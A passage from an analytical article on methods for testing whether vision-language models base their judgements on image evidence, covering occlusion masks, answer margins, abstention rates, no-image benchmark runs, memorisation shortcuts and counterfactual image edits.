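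The results also depended on the benchmark. On MME, which covers a wider range of tasks, a black box cut Qwen3-VL-32B's share of yes answers from 83% to 28%. The paper doesn't describe masking an equal-sized area elsewhere in the picture, so we can't calculate a retention gap from its results.

Margins fell even when the answer stayed the same. On 149 POPE photographs that contained the object, the average margin was 4.56, or odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes". It fell to 2.20 (9 to 1) with the object's pixels blacked out, 1.14 (3 to 1) with the whole box blacked out, and 1.05 with the object replaced. Blacking out the object's pixels lowered the margin on 86% of the photographs. The models were therefore using the object, but counting changed answers would often not have shown this.

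Few models used the "unknown" option. With three quarters of the picture black, Gemma-3-12B chose it 9% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 5% and the other five 2% or less. Two of the models chose it far more often under heavy random noise, Gemma-3-12B 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%. These two were apparently more likely to withhold a judgement when the whole picture looked bad than when part of it was missing.

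Lan, Walter and colleagues also asked for a list of likely objects and checked how high the object's name ranked among all the tokens the model could write first. Its median rank was 85 in the original photographs and 458 after the replacement. They take the low rank in the originals as a sign that the models represent the object only weakly. But a list can start with only one word, and a scene may contain dozens of objects, so a model could represent the object strongly and still rank its name 85th. The fall to 458 is better evidence that the object mattered.

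### Unchanged answers over changed representations

A model can also keep its answer while its internal state changes. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) changed pictures in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as shifting, rotating or cropping them, or adding a box of text. They compared the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer) before and after each change.

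For Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the picture moved its representation by an average of 4% of the typical distance between two unrelated pictures, and rotating the picture moved it by 9%. Adding a box with text such as "Answer is X" moved the representation by 78%, but changed the answer only 19% of the time.

The 78% comes from representations of the answer the model wrote, so part of it reflects differences in wording. Representations from just before the answer don't have this problem, and the text box still changed them much more than the shift did. Their average cosine similarity to the original was 0.87 with the text box and 0.99 with the shift.

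These changes were not evidence masks. A different representation is not in itself a fault, because the pictures differ. Given this finding, an unchanged answer is not enough to infer that the model processed both pictures in the same way. For an occlusion test, the margin is usually the more useful internal measure because it relates directly to the judgement.

In the same study, an empty box changed 4.3% of answers, a box of random characters changed 6.4%, and a box that suggested an answer changed 19.2%. This matters for mask design because text on a mask can change more answers than the mask itself. Larger models were not steadier. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version, but text that suggested an answer changed its judgement 27% of the time.

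### Withholding a judgement

A high abstention rate is useful only if the model abstains when the evidence is missing. If it outputs "can't tell" for half of all pictures, regardless of which region is hidden, the rate reflects only a general tendency to abstain.

Models seem more likely to withhold an answer when something visibly hides the information they need. *TRAPSBench* (2026) includes 15 kinds of question about physical events. In three of them, something blocks the view, such as a tunnel that two balls enter, and models withheld an answer 27% of the time. In the other 12, nothing blocked the view but the picture lacked the necessary information, and models withheld an answer 5% of the time. Prompting them to consider that information might be missing raised the rates to 68% and 35%.

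*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) checks whether models abstain on the right questions. It measures precision, the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. No model exceeded 55% on both when an obstacle hid the answer.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, compares medical images in which software has painted over a lesion with images that have an edit of the same shape elsewhere. The *evidence sensitivity gap* is the share of "absent" or "refer to a doctor" answers in the first set minus the share in the second. Gurram proves that if a rule decides when to abstain using only certain signals, such as the model's confidence, the gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of those signals in the two sets, so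 the rule can't separate the sets better than its signals do. Gurram screened 270 decision rules, and every apparent improvement came from answering "absent" or "refer" more often, not from telling the two kinds of image apart.

### Comparisons with people

Whether models judge partly hidden objects better or worse than people depends on the task. In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) showed 27 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 categories, such as "dog" and "car". Circular masks left between 7% and 100% of each photograph visible. The researchers gave the same photographs to 24 image classifiers. Those trained on both pictures and text beat the people on heavily masked photographs, while most of those trained on pictures alone did much worse.

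In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with 22 vision-language models. They added realistic obstacles to photographs and asked about the hidden parts, such as how many tyres a partly hidden truck has. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much worse than people. The human baseline came from only three volunteers, but the difference between the studies makes sense, because a fifth of a second leaves people little time to use context, and naming an object is easier than working out what its hidden side looks like.

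Both studies give credit for correctly guessing what the mask hides, but in a coherence test the same guess is suspect if the mask covers the decisive evidence. A model could therefore be good at recognising hidden objects but bad at withholding judgement, so neither study shows whether models or people are more coherent.

### Objections to masking

Masks create pictures unlike anything the model saw in training, so an answer may change because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Tousi and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on pictures often mistook masked objects for clocks or bottles, which have features that resemble the circular masks. The best control is a mask of the same size and fill over an irrelevant part of the picture, because it is just as unnatural. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) used this control on questions about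 small details in high-resolution photographs. Hiding the relevant detail lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 22.1 percentage points more than hiding an equal area elsewhere. The surroundings are little help with such questions, unlike with many in POPE.

A black mask that follows an object's outline can still reveal what the object is. In *Seeing without Looking*, the share of yes answers fell by another 10 to 31 points when the mask covered the whole box around the object instead of just the object. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because the box also hides more of the surroundings.

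Inpainting removes the silhouette but can leave other clues. Gurram tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which still reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions. Two trainee physicians also read a sample of the images without knowing which had been edited. They could hardly tell the edited images from the others, yet they reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Some signs of disease had probably survived the editing, so many of the models' answers may have been justified. The study's strongest evidence that current models report lesions that are no longer visible comes from colonoscopy images, where the physicians' readings best supported the erasures having worked and the recent models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

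Context can be legitimate evidence. If a terrace has five derelict houses and the mask covers a window in the sixth, a surveyor would also guess that the window is boarded up. Asking "Can you see a boarded-up window?" instead of "Is there one?" makes it clearer that guesses don't count. If guesses are acceptable, the margin should fall to the level the context supports rather than to zero. If 60% of similar terraces have a boarded-up window in that position, the margin should be 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. A margin still close to 2.94 would be too high.

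The last objection applies only to deleted tokens. An image encoder's output tokens may each contain information from other parts of the picture, so deleting an object's tokens may not remove all the information about it. Lan, Walter and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that tokens from different regions become more alike in the encoder's deeper layers.

Wang and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-4B, much of the detail about a region of a picture stays in that region's tokens. When they kept only the tokens inside the relevant box, the model answered 60.7% of questions correctly, about the same as with the whole picture (60.1%). With an equal number of tokens from elsewhere, it answered 38.0% correctly. Some of the detail may still spread to other tokens, because the rest of the picture has far more tokens than the small set they kept. Hiding the pixels before the picture reaches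 the encoder prevents this spreading, and is the only option for a tester who reaches the model through an API.

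## Telling stable use of evidence from memorised shortcuts

Suppose two models grade the same street photograph, and both correctly answer 4. One bases its answer on the buildings in the photograph, while the other recognises the street and recalls the street's grade from a published city survey. The planning analyst couldn't tell them apart by repeating the question, because both would answer 4 every time. More photographs from the same survey wouldn't help either, since both models would grade those correctly too.

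A result helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. When the buildings are visible, a model is equally likely to repeat a 4 whether it reads them or recalls the grade, but blacking them out makes a 4 less likely if the model was reading them. Suppose that with the buildings blacked out, a model that reads them would still answer 4 in 30% of cases, by guessing from the rest of the street, and a model that recalls the grade would do so in 95%. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, another 4 makes recall 76% likely (0.95 / 1.25), and any other grade makes reading 93% likely (0.70 / 0.75).

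Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the same problem affects training. Standard training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, and the gap between them is:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

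Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image V. If the image always determines the answer, the gap between them is 0.69 per question when half of the answers are "yes", but only 0.20 when 95% are "yes". In the second case, a model that never uses the image loses little.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind cannot separate the two models. This is strictly true only if the gap is zero. In the 95% example, the few questions with the answer "no" do separate them, so a tester who collected only those questions would soon know which model uses the image.

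### Four sources of false stability

The second model in the example had memorised a test item. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a real case of this in a well-known set of programming tasks. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some of the tasks.

Patterns in the question text can also reveal the answer. If a test asks about a boarded-up window only when the photograph shows one, "yes" is always correct. LLaVA-Med-7B appeared accurate on chest X-rays for this reason. Less obvious patterns include wrong options that are easy to eliminate and phrases that often accompany a particular diagnosis.

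The background of a picture can also prompt a memorised answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. Five models of that time were right about every unaltered picture in a sample, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17%. In 76% of cases they gave the answer that was correct for the original picture. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the background had apparently been prompting the usual answer.

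Finally, the second answer may be a stored copy of the first, or the model may have taken it from notes saved by a chat application. In either case, the repeat adds no information, even if the first answer rested on the evidence.

### Benchmarks without their images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks, once with the images and once without. The models weren't told that anything was missing. Without images, they kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

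In a separate test of 200 questions about non-existent images, such as what number is on a licence plate, models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a *mirage*. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from an image they falsely said was attached, repeating the request 200 times in each of five medical fields. Its diagnoses varied, and most were diseases. Mirages are therefore not always repeatable, at least when the prompt gives only the type of scan.

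To find out how much a benchmark's text reveals about the answers, the researchers trained a small text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the questions contain usable patterns, but weaker evidence that the frontier models were using them, because the small model had trained on the benchmark's own questions.

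Naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where this was tested, which suggests that the model had learned the dataset's patterns or seen some of its questions. The prompts in the main experiment also named the dataset, so those scores might have been lower without the name.

The other change was to tell GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and ask for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it did worse with this instruction in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the instruction also asked for written reasons, which may have contributed to the drop. Either way, a no-image test that tells the model to guess may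 underestimate how many questions it can answer without images.

### Correcting for chance

The figure of 70% to 80% is a ratio of two accuracies, and both include lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right without the image and 80% with it. The ratio is 75%. But random guessing would score 25%, so a fairer measure subtracts that from both, where a₀ is the accuracy without the image, a₁ the accuracy with it and c the accuracy expected from guessing:

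(a₀ − c) / (a₁ − c) = (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 64%

The correction is larger on yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 50% without the image and 70% with it has a ratio of 71%, but a corrected ratio of 0%.

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, so the correction can be applied to their data. MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) have five options per question, and MMMU-Pro has four.

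| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
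| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected ratios are still well above zero, which supports the main finding, but the effect is smaller than the one in the headline. The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images, and adding them raised its score by about 37 points. The counts may come from a different set of runs.

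Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, *B-Clean*, that deletes the questions models can answer without images. The tester runs every candidate model without images, removes each question that any model got right, and then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to remove. On the three benchmarks in the table, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions and changed the models' ranking on two.

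B-Clean also removes questions that models guess correctly by chance. If three models pick at random among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). With four options, the figure is 58%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a test that had no shortcuts. The remaining questions are also biased against the models, because every model answered them incorrectly without the image. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing.

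Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. A less strict way to clean the benchmark would be to run each model several times without images and remove only the questions it answers correctly more often than chance.

### Using the image when it is there

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. A doctor can often guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms but will still look at the scan. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

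Accuracy with and without the image sets a lower limit on how many answers the image affects. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% with the image, the image must have changed the answer on at least 20% of questions, apart from run-to-run variation, and it could have influenced the answer on all of them.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) also gives direct evidence that models use images. It showed models objects in unusual colours and asked what colour "this" object was. Every model was right more than 80% of the time. When asked the colour of "most" such objects, the models often gave the unusual colour from the picture. This is the opposite of a mirage, because in that experiment the picture overrode what the models had learned.

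POPE, the benchmark about objects in photographs, gave very different results from those in the Mirage study. Lan, Walter and colleagues found that, without images, five of their seven models had an accuracy of 50%, Molmo-7B-D 51% and Gemma-3-12B 57%. This is probably because the text of a question such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" gives a model almost no clue to the answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) explains that half of the correct answers are "yes" and half "no", and that many of the absent objects are plausible because they are common in other photographs or usually appear alongside things that are in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

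These same models often said that an object was still there after an editor had replaced it in the image. The two results are compatible because balanced questions remove only the clues in the text, and a photograph of a kitchen still suggests a refrigerator. A no-image test can't detect that shortcut, because it removes the background along with the object.

### Signals inside the model

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for the difference in the model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers, instead of in its answers. It uses *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict something about an answer from those numbers.

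They asked two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, questions from three of the benchmarks in the Mirage study, with and without images. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "mirage-like". If, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "non-mirage-like". They set the rest aside as ambiguous. To stop the probes from just learning topics, they had another model rephrase each question four times, and trained the probes on pairs of answers about the same image, one with each label.

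Linear probes trained on one set of internal numbers from these pairs were right 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers scored 45% to 67%. The probe scored higher than the classifier in every comparison, but by only about one point in a comparison with just 18 training examples. A different probe, which used the change in the internal numbers when the image was removed, scored 71% to 97%.

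The probes clearly detect something, but it may not be neglect of the image. The "mirage-like" label means only that the model gave the same answer without the image, which can happen when the model uses the image and the image supports the most likely answer. On a yes-or-no question, the two answers will also often match by chance. The probes were meant to show whether the model used the image, but they rely on labels that don't establish this. If the internal numbers recorded without the image include those from the model's reply, the highest-scoring probes could also simply be detecting the refusals that define one of the labels.

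Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. In some, the model answers from the text alone. In others, the question leads it to form a false internal picture, and it answers from that. Part of their evidence is a measure of how much the question's text helps:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely. The model still gave many mirage-like answers there, which is hard to explain if it was using only the text. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the model's internal numbers and checking whether the answers change as predicted.

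### Removing or swapping the image

If accuracy falls to chance without the image, neither the question text nor a memory it triggers can explain the score. The model could still be relying on background cues in the image or on a memory that the image triggers.

A model can score low without the image because it rightly declines to answer, so the tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would score 20%. Without the image, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, while GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined to answer.

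A wrong image is a harder test than a blank one. Ahmed and colleagues paired each question with the right image, a black image, an image of the same kind from another case, and an unrelated image. Before any extra training, models gave mirage answers to 45% to 88% of the questions with a black or wrong image. Training them to decline such questions cut this to between 3% and 18%, and most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind. But the trained models also declined some questions with the right image, from 3.5% to 25% of them across four training runs of one model.

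The equivalent test for the analyst is to pair the question about one street with a photograph of another. If the grade still matches the street in the question rather than the one in the photograph, it can't come from the buildings shown.

### Writing new questions

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when it was trained. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for memorisation by hiding one of a question's options and asking the model to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

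A model can still use some shortcuts on new questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) groups these shortcuts by which remedy fails to prevent them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the textbook passage behind a new question was in the training data, or if the question follows a pattern so common that the model doesn't need to reason.

Fresh tests also contain more mistakes. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set of programming tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about 540 images from existing benchmarks. Human reviewers had to correct 43% of the reference answers for the questions it wrote from the image alone.

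Those questions did depend on the images, since six open-weight models scored about 1% to 9% without them. With the images, InternVL3.5-8B scored 50% on the original questions and 16% on the ones written from the image alone. Some of that drop could come from losing familiar clues, but the new questions were also harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the model had relied on shortcuts.

### Rewording and shuffling

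Rewording a question tests whether a model has memorised its exact wording. A model with the underlying skill should do equally well on the original and reworded versions, while one that memorised the item should do better on the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this comparison because it avoids comparing older models with newer ones, which are more capable and also more likely to have seen the test. Rewording doesn't detect a model that has memorised a photograph and its grade, or one that gets the answer from the photograph's background.

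Shuffling the answer options tests whether a model has memorised the letter or position of the correct answer. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options in their 175 questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they take as a sign of shortcuts. With images it rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they say may be random variation. The fall is a difference of ten questions and the rise a difference of eight, so it is hard to treat one as a finding and the other as noise. Similar falls for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 make the shortcut interpretation somewhat more convincing, but repeated runs would have shown whether the changes were random variation.

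Replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions had a much larger effect. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, exactly chance level; with the image, it rose to 90.9%. Its earlier success without the image must have depended on the original options, which may have helped it rule out unlikely diagnoses or triggered a memory of the question.

Either change also defeats a cache that stores answers to identical requests. It doesn't defeat a chat application's memory.

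### Reversing the correct answer

The most informative control changes only the evidence, so that a different answer becomes correct. A model that uses the evidence should then change its answer, while a model that relies on any of the four sources should not.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built 554 pairs of images. In each pair, one image is normal and the other was edited to change the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. People answered 98.9% of questions correctly on the normal images and 97.5% on the edited ones, so the changes were easy to see. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the normal images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the edited ones.

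On the edited images, the models gave the usual number for that animal or object in 77% of their errors. If they had just been bad at counting, their errors would have been more spread out. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the shortcut came from recognising the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had been altered. The main results are for models with reasoning switched off, and switching it on for four of the models added 3.8 points.

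These pairs use subjects with a very familiar number of parts, where a model is most likely to rely on a memorised shortcut. An ordinary terraced street has no familiar number of parts, so the error rates may not apply to the analyst's task.

An edit can also make a question harder, so it is useful to test the model on the original image too. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into those that were correct, those that followed the usual expectation, and others. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones. Since it was wrong on more than a fifth of the originals, its errors on the altered images can't all be due to expectations. The test was also deliberately harsh, because the prompts reminded the models of what is usual before asking the question.

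Gu and colleagues swapped the image in 40 medical questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

The same approach works for text. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse than people on the altered ones. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), small changes to familiar school problems cut average scores by more than 50%. The paper discusses the objection that a model may treat the change as a typing error and answer the original problem. Newer models may do better than the ones tested in these studies.

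The analyst can make two edited copies of a photograph. In the first, an image editor makes the buildings derelict and leaves the street, the sky and an expensive parked car unchanged. In the second, it replaces the car with a rusty one and leaves the buildings unchanged. If the grade drops only in the first copy, the model is probably judging the buildings, and if it drops only in the second, the car.

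### Reading the results together

The table assumes that the tester has run each version of the input more than once, as described in the section on hiding part of the input, and knows the noise floor.

| Repeatable? | Accurate? | Judgement when the decisive evidence is hidden | Interpretation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Weakens or changes, but not under an irrelevant mask | Probably uses the evidence | Reverse the correct answer |
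| Yes | Yes | Stays the same | **Ambiguous**: a shortcut, a memorised item, or evidence still visible elsewhere | Remove the image, then reverse the correct answer |
| Yes | Yes | Changes, and equally under an irrelevant mask | **Ambiguous**: the model reacts to masks, and may or may not use the evidence | Try another fill, or an edit with no mask |
| Yes | No | Stays the same | Probably a default answer or a misleading shortcut | Count how often each judgement occurs |
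| Yes | No | Weakens or changes, but not under an irrelevant mask | Probably uses the evidence but misreads it, unless the answer key is wrong | Check the answer key and the type of error |
| Yes | No correct answer exists | Weakens or changes, but not under an irrelevant mask | Depends on the evidence, though nobody can say whether the judgement is right | Vary details that shouldn't matter |
| No | Yes, on average | Changes by more than the noise floor | Probably uses the evidence, with many borderline items | Add runs, or compare margins |
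| No | Yes or no | Changes by less than the noise floor | **Ambiguous**: too noisy to tell | Add runs, or compare margins |
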